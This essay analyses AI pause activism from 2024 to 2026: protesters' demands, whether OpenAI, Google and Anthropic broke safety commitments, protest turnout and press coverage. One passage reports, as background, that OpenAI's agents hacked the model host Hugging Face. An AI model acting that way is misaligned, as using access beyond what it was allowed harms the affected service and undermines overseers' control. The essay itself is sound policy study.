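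Pause advocates cannot apply the argument too strictly, because it would count against a pause as well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who believes superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone, refused to sign the Future of Life Institute's letter in 2023 because he thought governments had to ban frontier development outright. Stop AI could similarly complain that the word "pause" implies AGI will be acceptable later. Almost any demand that a government or company might grant will fall short of what somebody in the movement wants, so falling short does not by itself make a demand harmful.

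Which promise the protesters cite matters more. When PauseAI asks who tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, it is asking for information it can use to argue for a pause. Protesters who demand that a lab respect the thresholds in its safety framework come closer to endorsement, because the framework sets out the conditions under which the lab may continue. The argument has least force against protesters who ask a lab to keep a promise to stop, because they are asking for a pause, at least in the circumstances the promise covers.

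Protesters also have to decide what to do if they win. If Google had supplied the names and dates in July 2025, PauseAI could have thanked it and appeared to approve of the company. PauseAI could instead have moved straight on to a larger demand, and Google might have decided that concessions gained it nothing. Elmore's distinction between the small ask and the big ask makes it easier to move on in good faith, because the company has known about the larger demand from the start.

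### Asking the labs for a new promise

Michaël Trazzi, an activist and former AI researcher, addressed his demand to a lab, but the demand was about stopping. *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind* reproduces his statement from the start of his hunger strike in September 2025. In it, he expressed support for Reichstadter's strike outside Anthropic and urged everyone at DeepMind, from the directors down, to help end the race. He asked Hassabis himself to commit publicly to a conditional pause. Trazzi considered this reasonable given what Hassabis had already said about safety, and thought DeepMind might agree.

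The condition is meant to address the prisoner's dilemma named in the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better for itself by pressing on, whatever the others do, even though all of them would prefer that everyone stopped. A lab that stops alone loses its position, but a conditional promise avoids that risk because the lab has to stop only if its rivals do.

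However, the exact condition matters a lot. If every lab promises to pause once all the others have paused, they could all keep the promise without ever pausing, because each would be waiting for the rest. If each lab instead promises to pause once all the others have made the same promise, the pause begins when the last one signs. Trazzi's later group, Stop the AI Race, demands that each chief executive commit to pausing if every other major lab "credibly does the same". "The same" most naturally means pausing, rather than promising to pause, so the labs would still need to agree on a date. Someone would also have to decide which labs count as major and how to check that they had stopped, in China as well as the United States.

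Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* had already proposed a way for developers to pause together. When a model fails a set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain research and development, and other developers hear of the result and pause too. This settles who pauses first. But all developers may continue until a model fails, and the scheme depends on the kind of tests that Miotti considered inadequate.

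Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, objected to the hunger strikes while they were under way. He thought a hunger strike could be powerful if the demand was just and the target would either concede or look like a villain, but that these strikes did not meet that standard. In his view, a hunger strike is designed to make the target look evil for letting someone suffer, while other protests can condemn a particular decision. Trazzi replied that he had not portrayed Hassabis as a villain, and that most of Samin's criticism applied to Reichstadter's strike, not his own.

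Samin also thought Trazzi was asking for the wrong thing. He called it "vanishingly unlikely" that all the other companies would agree to stop unless the US government told them to. He thought a statement from DeepMind would usefully communicate its position, but the commitment would do nothing because its condition would never be met. He suggested asking labs to ask the government to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China did the same.

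Another participant in the discussion liked the demand for much the same reason that Samin disliked it. DeepMind could agree while giving up almost nothing, because the other companies would not agree, and pause advocates would gain a major publicity win. Samin answered that this would not help in reality. That is true if the purpose is to get one lab after another to stop. But having the head of a leading lab say that everyone ought to stop helps make a pause respectable, even if nobody stops yet.

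### Hassabis's answer and the marches of 2026

Hassabis came close to saying so at Davos in January 2026. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate for a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too, so that regulation and society could catch up. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes Robert Wright's account, in which his answer began "I think so". He then described his old dream that the field would collaborate scientifically as AGI approached.

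Stop the AI Race made good use of this on the event page for its march in March, which said that Hassabis was already open to a conditional pause and that this had been the main request of the protest at Google DeepMind the previous September (quoted in SFist, 2026). "Open to" is fair, but Hassabis had not promised anything. Chang's question assumed that the other labs were willing, and he said only that he thought he would advocate a pause in that situation. Trazzi drew this distinction himself in July, when he referred readers to his explanation on the group's website of why chief executives who say what they expect to do have not committed to doing it.

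A broken promise also prompted the March protest. Trazzi (2026) announced it in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, noting that it came after Anthropic had removed the commitment to pause from its RSP. The protesters could therefore criticise Anthropic for withdrawing one promise to pause while asking it for another. This avoids the problem of implied endorsement, because the promise they wanted was about stopping.

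The demand also had a practical advantage. The writer Robin Sloan, who joined a later march from OpenAI to Anthropic, would have skipped a march with the general message that AI is bad. He came because this one had a concrete objective that the labs could conceivably meet. PauseAI makes a similar case for its small asks. But SFist noted that the organisers had not said explicitly what they wanted to accomplish during a pause. Hubinger had made much the same criticism in 2023, and the single demand still includes no condition for resuming.

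Stop the AI Race marched again on 11 July with the same demand, and it had to hold together a broad coalition. Financial Express (2026) reports that the marchers' concerns included rising rents, job cuts and environmental harm as well as existential risk, and that the companies had not directly responded to the group's demands.

In the following weeks, people at the labs began to do something closer to what Samin had suggested. More than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need for this with White House officials. According to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*, Hassabis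 proposed an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch, with a coordinated slowdown between labs if it found major risks. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Pachocki's view that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer". None of these statements is a promise to stop, but the people who made them accept that the labs need outside help to slow down.

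Stop the AI Race then changed its target. Trazzi observed in September that Amodei and Altman had called for government intervention and that the US government had yet to respond. So the group marched to San Francisco's City Hall to ask the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause in the city. It was also a partner in a national walkout set for 20 October, which Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* advertised with the demand "Freeze AI Now".

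In November, a few days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Stop the AI Race organised rallies in about twenty cities. According to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*, the protesters wanted the two presidents to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence, or AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities. Clémence Peyrot, director of the French group Pause IA, said that people could not trust companies to guarantee their safety. In Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»*, Zack M. Davis, a marcher in San Francisco, argued for a treaty on the grounds that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI gets ahead, and if only the United States slows down, China does.

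By then the group had largely come to accept Samin's view of who could stop the race. But governments can also refuse. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), a brief report from a minor outlet, reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. A public promise from the labs to stop together might still be useful, because it would make it harder for a government to claim that its own companies would never accept a pause.

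## Were the promises broken?

Each time protesters have accused a lab of breaking a promise, someone has objected that the promise was not quite what they described. Mikhail Samin, who attended the 2024 protest at OpenAI and was working on a website about a moratorium, thought the protest's publicity misled people about what the company had done. In 2025 a critic of the parliamentarians' letter doubted that Google had broken any commitment. When Anthropic rewrote its RSP in February 2026, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, answered that the company had always been free to revise it. Karnofsky works for the accused company, but people who are as worried about AI as the protesters have made similar objections.

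They think campaigners tend to describe a promise as firmer, broader or more official than it was, and then accuse the company of breaking this improved version. To see whether they are right, we can put four questions to any broken-promise charge:

1. Who promised what to whom? A rule that a company imposes on its customers is not a promise by the company to the public.
2. How did the company qualify the promise? Phrases such as "as appropriate" can allow conduct that a summary of the promise seems to rule out.
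3. Did the company breach the promise or openly change it? Withdrawing a promise can be as bad as breaching it, but it is a different thing to accuse someone of.
4. Did anyone rely on it? People may have taken a job, supported a company or put off writing a law because of a promise. They lose something when the company drops it, even if the small print allowed that.

### OpenAI and the Pentagon, 2024

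In her corrected announcement, Holly Elmore no longer confused OpenAI's usage policy with its charter, but she still said that OpenAI had dropped its ban on military use and then taken on the Pentagon as a client. She concluded that nobody could trust a company whose "ethical and safety boundaries" could be "revised out of convenience".

Samin (2024), in *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project*, accepted that the mix-up over the charter was an honest mistake. ("EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) But he objected that the announcement still left out three facts: OpenAI was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on open-source cybersecurity tools; it was discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans; and its policy still prohibited customers from using its services to develop weapons or harm people. Without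 these facts, a reader would probably imagine work much closer to combat.

Samin also thought the announcement wrongly implied that OpenAI had to remove a rule before it could sign up the military. The usage policy covered the service OpenAI offered to the public. As far as Samin knew, it had never prevented the company from making a separate agreement with the Pentagon, even one about weapons.

The day after the protest, he spoke to three participants who were surprised to learn what the Pentagon work involved. Three or four pro-Palestinian activists had come because they thought OpenAI might be helping Israel's military. These are a few conversations reported by someone who already disliked the publicity, so they don't show how many people it misled. But the three participants said they would gladly have attended a more general protest about OpenAI's recklessness, which suggests that the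 organisers could have been more accurate without losing them. Samin proposed that people should become more likely to support a protest as they learn more about the facts, which seems to me the right test of any campaign's publicity.

One commenter, Jason, largely agreed with him. He thought the announcement would significantly mislead someone who knew little about AI safety, and that such a person would be unlikely to listen to the group again once they found out. In his view, it made little difference whether the document was a charter or a usage policy. He also worried that people who conclude both sides are spinning the facts will usually do nothing, which helps the more powerful side, in this case the AI industry.

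Elmore replied that she and her proofreaders knew the subject too well to realize that people would assume the work involved combat or weapons. She had mentioned in other communications that the policy still ruled out weapons. She objected strongly to the word "deceptive", which implies intent, and Jason took no position on her intent. On 31 January Samin had warned her about the wording, but she thought he was asking for more detail than a short announcement could hold. She said that in hindsight she would have removed the language that implied hypocrisy. She still thought the start of work with the military was worth protesting, since cybersecurity could lead to more of it.

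A commenter who spoke for the forum LessWrong made the strongest objection to the charge, which is that terms of service are mostly commitments by users to a company. LessWrong's own terms ask users not to send too many automated requests, but the forum has never promised to refuse those requests, and it makes exceptions for search engines. By the same reasoning, OpenAI did not break a commitment when it lifted a restriction on its customers. The commenter found the framing "kind of deceptive", though not especially egregious.

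By banning military use, OpenAI told the public something about its values, and people may reasonably think less of it for lifting the ban without an announcement. But a statement of values is much weaker than a promise, and it is hard to say who had relied on this one. The charge that OpenAI broke its word therefore fails at the first question. This does not undermine the small ask, because people can want OpenAI to refuse military clients whether or not it ever said it would. Elmore made roughly this point when she explained why the correction had not led her to rethink the protest.

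At least some press coverage included the missing context. The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* called the document "terms of service" and mentioned that the Pentagon work was reportedly on cybersecurity.

### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025

The charge against Google is stronger because Google signed the Seoul commitments, which concern its own conduct. Most of the facts are also public. PauseAI compiled many of the dates, and the rest appear in Fortune's *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) and TIME's article on the parliamentarians' letter.

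| Date in 2025 | What Google did or disclosed | What outsiders still did not know |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, with no safety report | How anyone had tested it |
| 2 April | Told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" | The results, and whether outsiders took part |
| 3 April | Told TechCrunch that it had published no model card because the release was experimental | The same |
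| 16 April | Published a model card with a brief section on safety tests | Most of the results, and whether outsiders took part |
| 28 April | Added 17 pages on specific evaluations and a mention of external testers | Who the testers were, and whether they included a government |
| Late June | Published a longer technical report | The same |
| Late August | Told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, among others | When the private testers received it |

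Google also told TIME that UK AISI had received the model only after its release on 25 March.

The "experimental" label is a weak defense for Google. Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that such releases were a limited way to collect feedback before the real launch, when Google would publish a model card. But days earlier Google had opened the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and a signatory of the letter, compared this to a car manufacturer asking the public to report back when the brakes fail. The Seoul text leaves "deploying" undefined, but any ordinary definition would include a product that anyone can use for free.

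#### Spirit and letter

PauseAI accuses Google of violating the spirit of commitment I and the letter of commitment VIII. In AGORA's copy, commitment I requires signatories to assess the risks of their models "across the AI lifecycle, including before deploying that model or system". The assessments "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", and the text gives independent evaluators and "home governments" as examples of external evaluators.

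Google said it had tested the model internally before release. If so, it may have complied with the letter of commitment I, since "as appropriate" leaves the company some room to decide when it needs outside results. The mention of home governments doesn't give UK AISI a special claim either. The text defines a company's home government as the government of the country where it is headquartered, and Nolan and Kahn pointed out that for Google this is the United States. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google signed the commitments.

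PauseAI was right, then, to allege only a breach of spirit. Its reasons are slightly odd, though, because it cites the report's late publication and failure to mention external testing, while commitment I is about assessing risks, not publishing the results. A defender of the letter later explained that the delay suggested Google had not tested the model thoroughly before release and had done no external testing at all. This was an inference when PauseAI made the charge. Google's admission about UK AISI later supported part of it, because an institute that receives a model after the public does cannot help the company decide whether to release it. The defender thought it very likely that the other testers had also received the model late, but Google's statement does not settle that.

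Publication falls under commitment VII, which PauseAI's background document does not quote. Signatories must "provide public transparency", except where this "would increase risk" or would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to society to justify it. They should still share withheld details with trusted parties, including their home governments. Google could point out that the commitment sets no deadline. It would have more trouble using the exceptions, because it published the evaluations five weeks after release and named several testers in August. If the information was safe to publish later, it is hard to see why it was too dangerous or sensitive in March.

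Commitment VIII, to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing the risks, has no such exceptions. "If at all" means a company doesn't have to involve any government, but it also makes silence harder to excuse, because a company that involved none can satisfy the commitment by saying so.

PauseAI calls Google's failure to answer reporters an explicit violation of commitment VIII. That is a little too strong, because the commitment does not mention reporters, set a date or clearly require an explanation for each model. A company might argue that a general account of its work with outside testers is enough. But the commitment is meant to let people find out who checks a lab's models, and for about five months they could not learn this about Google's most capable one. Google seems to have fallen short of the commitment on any ordinary reading.

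The critic mentioned at the start of this section was thinking of a different clause, the promise in the Seoul preamble to report publicly on models' capabilities and limitations. The critic noted that neither this clause nor the White House commitment to publish reports says they must appear on the day of release. The critic would have preferred a deadline of a month after release, because a stricter one might lead labs to rush their evaluations. Others replied that people naturally understand a promise to report on a model as a promise to do so in time to be useful, and that if Google had meant "within two months" it should have said so. After reading PauseAI's background document, the critic conceded that on balance Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments, but didn't care much about these particular ones.

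#### How PauseAI's wording changed

PauseAI's announcement of the June protest exists in two versions, and the differences show how easily a campaign can overstate a promise. In what appears to be the earlier version, PauseAI wrote that Google had pledged to test its models "with independent third-party evaluators before release". Google had promised only to consider outside results where appropriate, not to obtain them before every launch. PauseAI added that Google appeared to have violated all three sets of commitments it had made: the Seoul commitments, the White House commitments and the G7's code of conduct. It asked Google to "conduct proper external testing before releasing AI models".

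In the later version, PauseAI wrote that Google had said it would consider results from independent evaluators "as appropriate". It now alleged that Google had violated the White House and G7 commitments "at least in spirit", and it asked for timely reports on whatever testing Google did before deployment. These corrections made the accusation match the documents much more closely. They also weakened it, since outside testing before release is probably what most people at the protest cared about.

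Some errors remained. Both versions say Google promised "full transparency" without mentioning the exceptions, and both date its adoption of the G7 code to 2025 instead of 2023. Reporters made small mistakes too. TIME and Nolan both date the Seoul summit to February 2024, three months too early.

Google denied the charge and told both publications that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". This may be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, which was about when the checks happened and when Google disclosed them. A reader who saw only this statement would probably assume that UK AISI had examined the model before its public release.

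#### The companies that PauseAI left alone

The same critic ranked Google third at worst among the labs for publishing its evaluations, well ahead of Meta and xAI. The record partly supports this. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had still published no safety report for it at the end of August. Nolan reported that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's first effort. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a report on its Deep Research tool, the same time Google took to publish its model card, and published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". xAI, Meta and OpenAI had all signed the Seoul commitments.

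Miller told TIME that PauseAI UK was concerned about the other cases too. Google DeepMind's London headquarters and better reputation are reasonable reasons to target it, and a charge against Google can still be true even though xAI deserves a worse one. But people who hear only about Google may conclude that it is the least careful lab. Campaigners can prevent this by adding a sentence about the other labs.

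The White House commitment covers only models more powerful than the current frontier. Google could not excuse itself on that ground, as OpenAI had for GPT-4.1, because it had advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Nolan and Kahn thought the model was almost certainly covered. The commitment also makes an exception for dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to describe in public, but that can only justify leaving details out of a report, not failing to publish one.

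People had also relied on Google's promises, at least in a general way. TIME noted that without binding rules, lawmakers and the public have depended largely on voluntary pledges to learn about the risks of these models. UK AISI had more specific grounds for its expectations because Google had given it earlier Gemini models to evaluate.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2026

Anthropic's case is almost the reverse of Google's. Hardly anyone disputes what the company did, but people disagree about whether it counts as breaking a promise.

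In the first RSP, Anthropic undertook to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of its next models if the safeguards they needed were not ready. Version 3.0, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, describe what else changed:

- Anthropic moved some of its most demanding safeguards into a list of "industry-wide recommendations", which it hopes everyone will adopt but does not promise to adopt alone. These include security strong enough to stop a state from stealing its models.
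- It used to specify safeguards for two levels beyond its current models. It now specifies them for one.
- It had promised to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It no longer promises this.
- It kept the safeguards already in place and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do. It also kept an annual outside review of whether it follows its main procedures.
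- It added Risk Reports, to appear every three to six months and to cover some models that it uses only internally, and a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "no hard commitments".

So Anthropic withdrew a promise about the future without lowering its current protections. It announced the change before its policy had required it to pause for any model. By the third of the four questions, this is a withdrawal and not a breach.

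#### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky went further and argued that Anthropic had never bound itself. The company could always revise the RSP, and the text had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. But he saw the original RSP as a first version for the company to improve, and was frustrated that people treated any loosening of it as dishonourable. He wanted them to judge each change on its merits.

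He thought this change was good for three main reasons. First, if Anthropic paused alone, less careful companies would see an opportunity and Anthropic would look alarmist, because when it could no longer prove its models were safe, it would probably be unable to prove they were dangerous. Second, the promise distorted the company's judgement by putting staff under enormous pressure to find that a model had not crossed a threshold, since they might have to stop work if they declared that it had. He had felt this pressure himself, but did not think it had led to unreasonable decisions. Third, if Anthropic was going to abandon the commitment, it was better to do so early and openly than when the commitment became inconvenient.

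The history of the escape clause partly supports him. According to Williams and Freund, the first RSP allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the broader second version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, but Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Anyone who read that version carefully knew the commitment was conditional. TIME's report on the change described the old policy as having "categorically barred" Anthropic from training some models, and did not mention this exception.

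But the escape clause doesn't cover everything Anthropic did in 2026. It applied when a competitor reached a dangerous threshold first, whereas version 3.0 allows Anthropic to be the first to reach it. The company was entitled to rewrite its policy, but it cannot defend the new policy by saying the old one already allowed the same conduct.

#### Mowshowitz on reliance

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, considers who relied on the promise. He agrees with much of Karnofsky's case. He thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not follow the old policy, and points out that almost none of its critics think it should pause merely because it once said it would. But he argues that a company can be right to break a promise and still owe something to the people who believed it.

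His evidence is what Anthropic's employees told people. Evan Hubinger, who helped draft the RSP, had told a critic that the conditions under which Anthropic "commits to pausing" were "very clear", and scolded the critic for not having read the document. Oliver Habryka, who had long questioned Anthropic staff about the company's promises, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Habryka thought that the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should hold the company accountable for having made the promise.

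Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict ones. If he is right, Anthropic benefited from the promise before withdrawing it.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted part of this. He wrote that much of the first RSP, and many statements by employees in 2023 and 2024, had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they turned out to be, which showed "pretty poor judgement". He said he had acted poorly too. He agreed that the RSP had played some role in recruitment. But he thought critics had taken Hubinger's remark out of context, and he disputed that the RSP had held back regulation, because Anthropic had hoped governments would turn such policies into law. Hubinger maintained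 that he had only been describing the limits the RSP set, not saying that Anthropic would never change them.

Both sides can be right about the facts. A landlord's lease may let him end a tenancy with a month's notice, even though he keeps assuring the tenant that she can stay for years. If she turns down another flat and he then gives her a month's notice, he has not breached the lease. She can still complain that he misled her, and she would be foolish to accept his next assurance. Anthropic's critics are in much the same position. They relied partly on the text and partly on what employees said about it, and the employees' statements are much harder for a protester to quote.

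Anthropic had also appeared to break an earlier commitment. Ruben Bloom recalled Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company had committed not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic later released some of the most capable models in the world, and people told him that the RSP was now the reason to worry less. Mowshowitz had also believed in the earlier commitment, but he accepts that Anthropic may never strictly have made it.

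Campaigners can therefore say accurately that Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, as Trazzi did when he announced the march of March 2026. They would be wrong to say that Anthropic violated its RSP. "Broke its promise" falls between the two, and a campaigner who uses it should be ready to explain the escape clause and the assurances.

### Scoring every company at once

Protesters choose their cases, so we can't learn much from three accusations about how well labs keep their promises in general. Measuring that requires checking every company against the same list, which Wang, Huang and colleagues did in 2025 for the White House commitments. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 signatories on it, using only what the companies had made public.

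OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting unreleased models against theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores mostly measure whether the public can tell if a company has kept its promises, so they don't show that the average company broke nearly half of them. For example, the companies promised to invest in security, but one that guards its models well and publishes nothing about it gets the same zero for that commitment as one that leaves its models unprotected. The finding is still useful to pause advocates, because a promise that nobody can check gives little reassurance, but it supports a weaker accusation than evidence that a company broke its promise would.

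Protesters' choice of target can be only loosely related to a company's overall record. The lab they accused in 2024 scored highest in the ranking a year later, and its usage policy was not among its promises to the White House.

The Seoul commitments are harder to judge because so much depends on what is "appropriate", but one is simple. Each signatory had to publish a safety framework by the summit in France in February 2025. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the UK government had listed more by then. Williams and Freund count 12 companies, including Anthropic, that had adopted such frameworks by early 2026. If their count is complete, at least four signatories, and probably more, had not published one a year after the deadline. This is a rough estimate, because some companies may have published documents that Williams and Freund would not consider similar to an RSP.

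At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a late April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute this access. The Seoul commitments, which ask companies to consider outside test results only "as appropriate", followed less than a month later.

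## Do specific grievances win more press and allies?

Holly Elmore wanted a small demand because it would give reporters a reason to cover her protest, and PauseAI UK hoped that a letter about broken promises would impress politicians. By the end of 2026, campaigners had held enough protests with different demands to compare these hopes with the results. The accusation against Google attracted the most prominent signatories, while marches for a pause drew the biggest crowds. But crowd size is weak evidence about the demands, partly because turnout also depends on things like the day of the week.

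### How many people came

Attendance figures for these protests are rough, and many come from the organisers. PauseAI announced more than 100 attendees for its mock trial outside Google DeepMind in June 2025, but only a few dozen came, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report on a later march. About 60 volunteers from around the world were in London that month for PauseAI's first conference. If most of them joined the protest, "a few dozen" is a little low, but much of the crowd had travelled to London for the conference and not because of Google.

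The later march, in London on 28 February 2026, was much larger. Transformer gives an estimate of 300 people at its peak. Pull the Plug, which organised it with PauseAI, counted 500 over the whole day, including an assembly afterwards where small groups discussed their fears about AI. Both figures can be right, since people come and go. The two organisations brought roughly equal numbers, so PauseAI's share of the peak was perhaps 150 to 200.

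Stop the AI Race drew nearly 200 people in San Francisco in March 2026, by Michaël Trazzi's count. Estimates for its July march there range from over 200 to about 400. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* takes its figure from the San Francisco Chronicle. RF-News' *San Francisco* gives around 350, and Financial Express about 400. Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, a picture report for the local news site Mission Local, reported "hundreds".

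Other protests were far smaller. ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024) reported about 20 people at one of PauseAI's demonstrations before the Seoul summit, in London. In early March 2026, about three dozen people went to OpenAI's headquarters to protest its new Pentagon contract, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*.

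KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office on 20 October 2026, the day of the national walkout. Rallies took place in 50 cities and on college campuses, so this one count is weak evidence of the national total. UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*, a summary of a France 24 report, gives a slightly higher number of cities but also no national total.

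The last big protests were in November. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* describes hundreds of people marching with PauseAI UK. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* reports more than 100 people at the protest in San Francisco on the day Anthropic went public. UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*, which summarises The Guardian, reports about three dozen, but that count was at 11 a.m., and a second group arrived at noon.

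| Date and place | Demand | Turnout | Other outlets | Allies | Pause in the coverage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 12 Feb 2024, San Francisco | OpenAI to refuse military clients; a pause | VentureBeat and The Decoder: dozens | Bloomberg | No AGI; a few pro-Palestinian activists | Yes |
| Mon 13 May 2024, London and other cities | A pause | ReadWrite: about 20 in London | Wired | None reported | Yes |
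| Mon 30 June 2025, London | Google DeepMind to keep its commitments | PauseAI: more than 100; Transformer: a few dozen | Islington Tribune | None reported | Yes |
| Fri 29 Aug 2025, open letter | The same | 63 signatories | TIME, Fortune | Parliamentarians from more than ten parties | Not in the headlines |
| Sat 28 Feb 2026, London | A pause; citizens' assemblies on AI | Transformer: 300 at the peak; Pull the Plug: 500 over the day | MIT Technology Review, The Independent, The Wall Street Journal | Pull the Plug, Global Action Plan | Yes |
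| Tue 3 March 2026, San Francisco | No military AI or mass surveillance | Platformer: about three dozen | None found | Climate and tax campaigners | No |
| Weekend of 21 March 2026, San Francisco | A conditional pause | Futurism: nearly 200 | SFist | PauseAI, QuitGPT | Yes |
| Sat 11 July 2026, San Francisco | A conditional pause | Hindustan Times: over 200; RF-News: around 350; Financial Express: about 400 | San Francisco Chronicle, Reuters | PauseAI, QuitGPT, Stop AI, Evitable, AI Action | Yes |
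| Thu 17 Sept 2026, San Francisco | A pause, a treaty and a local "AI Emergency" | Africanews: dozens | None found | None reported | Yes |
| Tue 20 Oct 2026, 50 US cities | A freeze | KQED: about two dozen at OpenAI | France 24, local television | 18 partner organisations | Yes |
| A weekend in Nov 2026, London | A pause | Yeni Şafak: hundreds | Anadolu | None reported | Yes |
| Thu 19 Nov 2026, San Francisco and New York | Mainly a ban on recursive self-improvement | IBTimes UK: more than 100 in San Francisco; UA.News: about three dozen there by 11 a.m., about 30 in New York | The Guardian | Former lab researchers, Stop AI | Some: "Freeze AI" flags in New York |

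The marches that clearly drew hundreds of people all demanded a pause and took place at weekends, while the street protests about a specific grievance all took place on a Monday or a Tuesday, when most people are at work. It is fairer to compare only weekday protests, and among those, demanding a pause had almost no advantage in turnout. Weekday protests for a pause drew about 20 people in London in 2024 and "dozens" in San Francisco in September 2026. Protests against OpenAI's usage policy, Google's late report and the Pentagon contract also drew dozens.

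The strategy can influence the choice of day. PauseAI US timed its 2024 protest for the end of the working day because it wanted OpenAI's employees to see it. A group that accuses a company has a reason to protest when the staff are there, even if fewer of its supporters can come.

Stop the AI Race drew hundreds in July and dozens in September, in the same city and with the same lead organiser. The demand had changed slightly to include the request to City Hall, but that can hardly explain so large a drop. If other factors can change turnout this much, we can't conclude much from the difference between June 2025 and February 2026.

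Organisers' effort is one of those factors. Joseph Miller has said that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests always correlates strongly with the work put into organising them. He says the February 2025 protest in London was small because he was too busy to do much for it. Two organisations backed the February 2026 march, which also had more preparation.

News about AI also changed. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a republished press report from October 2026, says that PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups worldwide doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI model host Hugging Face in July. Then 681 people signed up in the week when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That was more than thirteen times the weekly number before the hack. PauseAI did not cause either event, and neither involved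 a broken promise.

These surges should have helped the September march in San Francisco, which took place nine days after Coxon's warning. Only dozens of people came, perhaps because marching to City Hall on a Thursday takes more effort than signing up on a website.

### What reporters picked up

The 2024 protest at OpenAI is the best test of Elmore's idea that a small demand attracts reporters but people remember the bigger one. The coverage matched that prediction. VentureBeat and The Decoder both cited the change to OpenAI's usage policy to explain the protest, but both opened with the demand to stop AGI, and The Decoder called AGI the protesters' "main concern".

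Longterm Wiki, which mirrors the protest's event page, also lists articles by Bloomberg and ReadWrite that seem to have emphasized the small ask instead. The Bloomberg article's web address describes a protest that "focuses on military work", and ReadWrite's includes "stop working with Pentagon". Web addresses usually follow headlines, so readers who skimmed probably learned only about the small ask.

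In interviews, Elmore could connect the two. When a VentureBeat reporter asked her about the Pentagon, she said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had boasted in June 2023 that the board could fire him, and that in November it turned out that it couldn't. She said the usage policy was similar, and asked what the point of such policies was if they didn't restrict the company. She used both examples to argue that the industry needed outside regulation rather than self-regulation.

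PauseAI could get coverage without any such complaint. ReadWrite reported on its London protest in May 2024, although only about 20 people attended and no company had just broken a promise. The Seoul summit the following week made the protest timely. But with no new fact to report about a company, ReadWrite devoted much of its article to the protesters' methods, drawing on a piece in Wired to discuss whether PauseAI should stage sit-ins.

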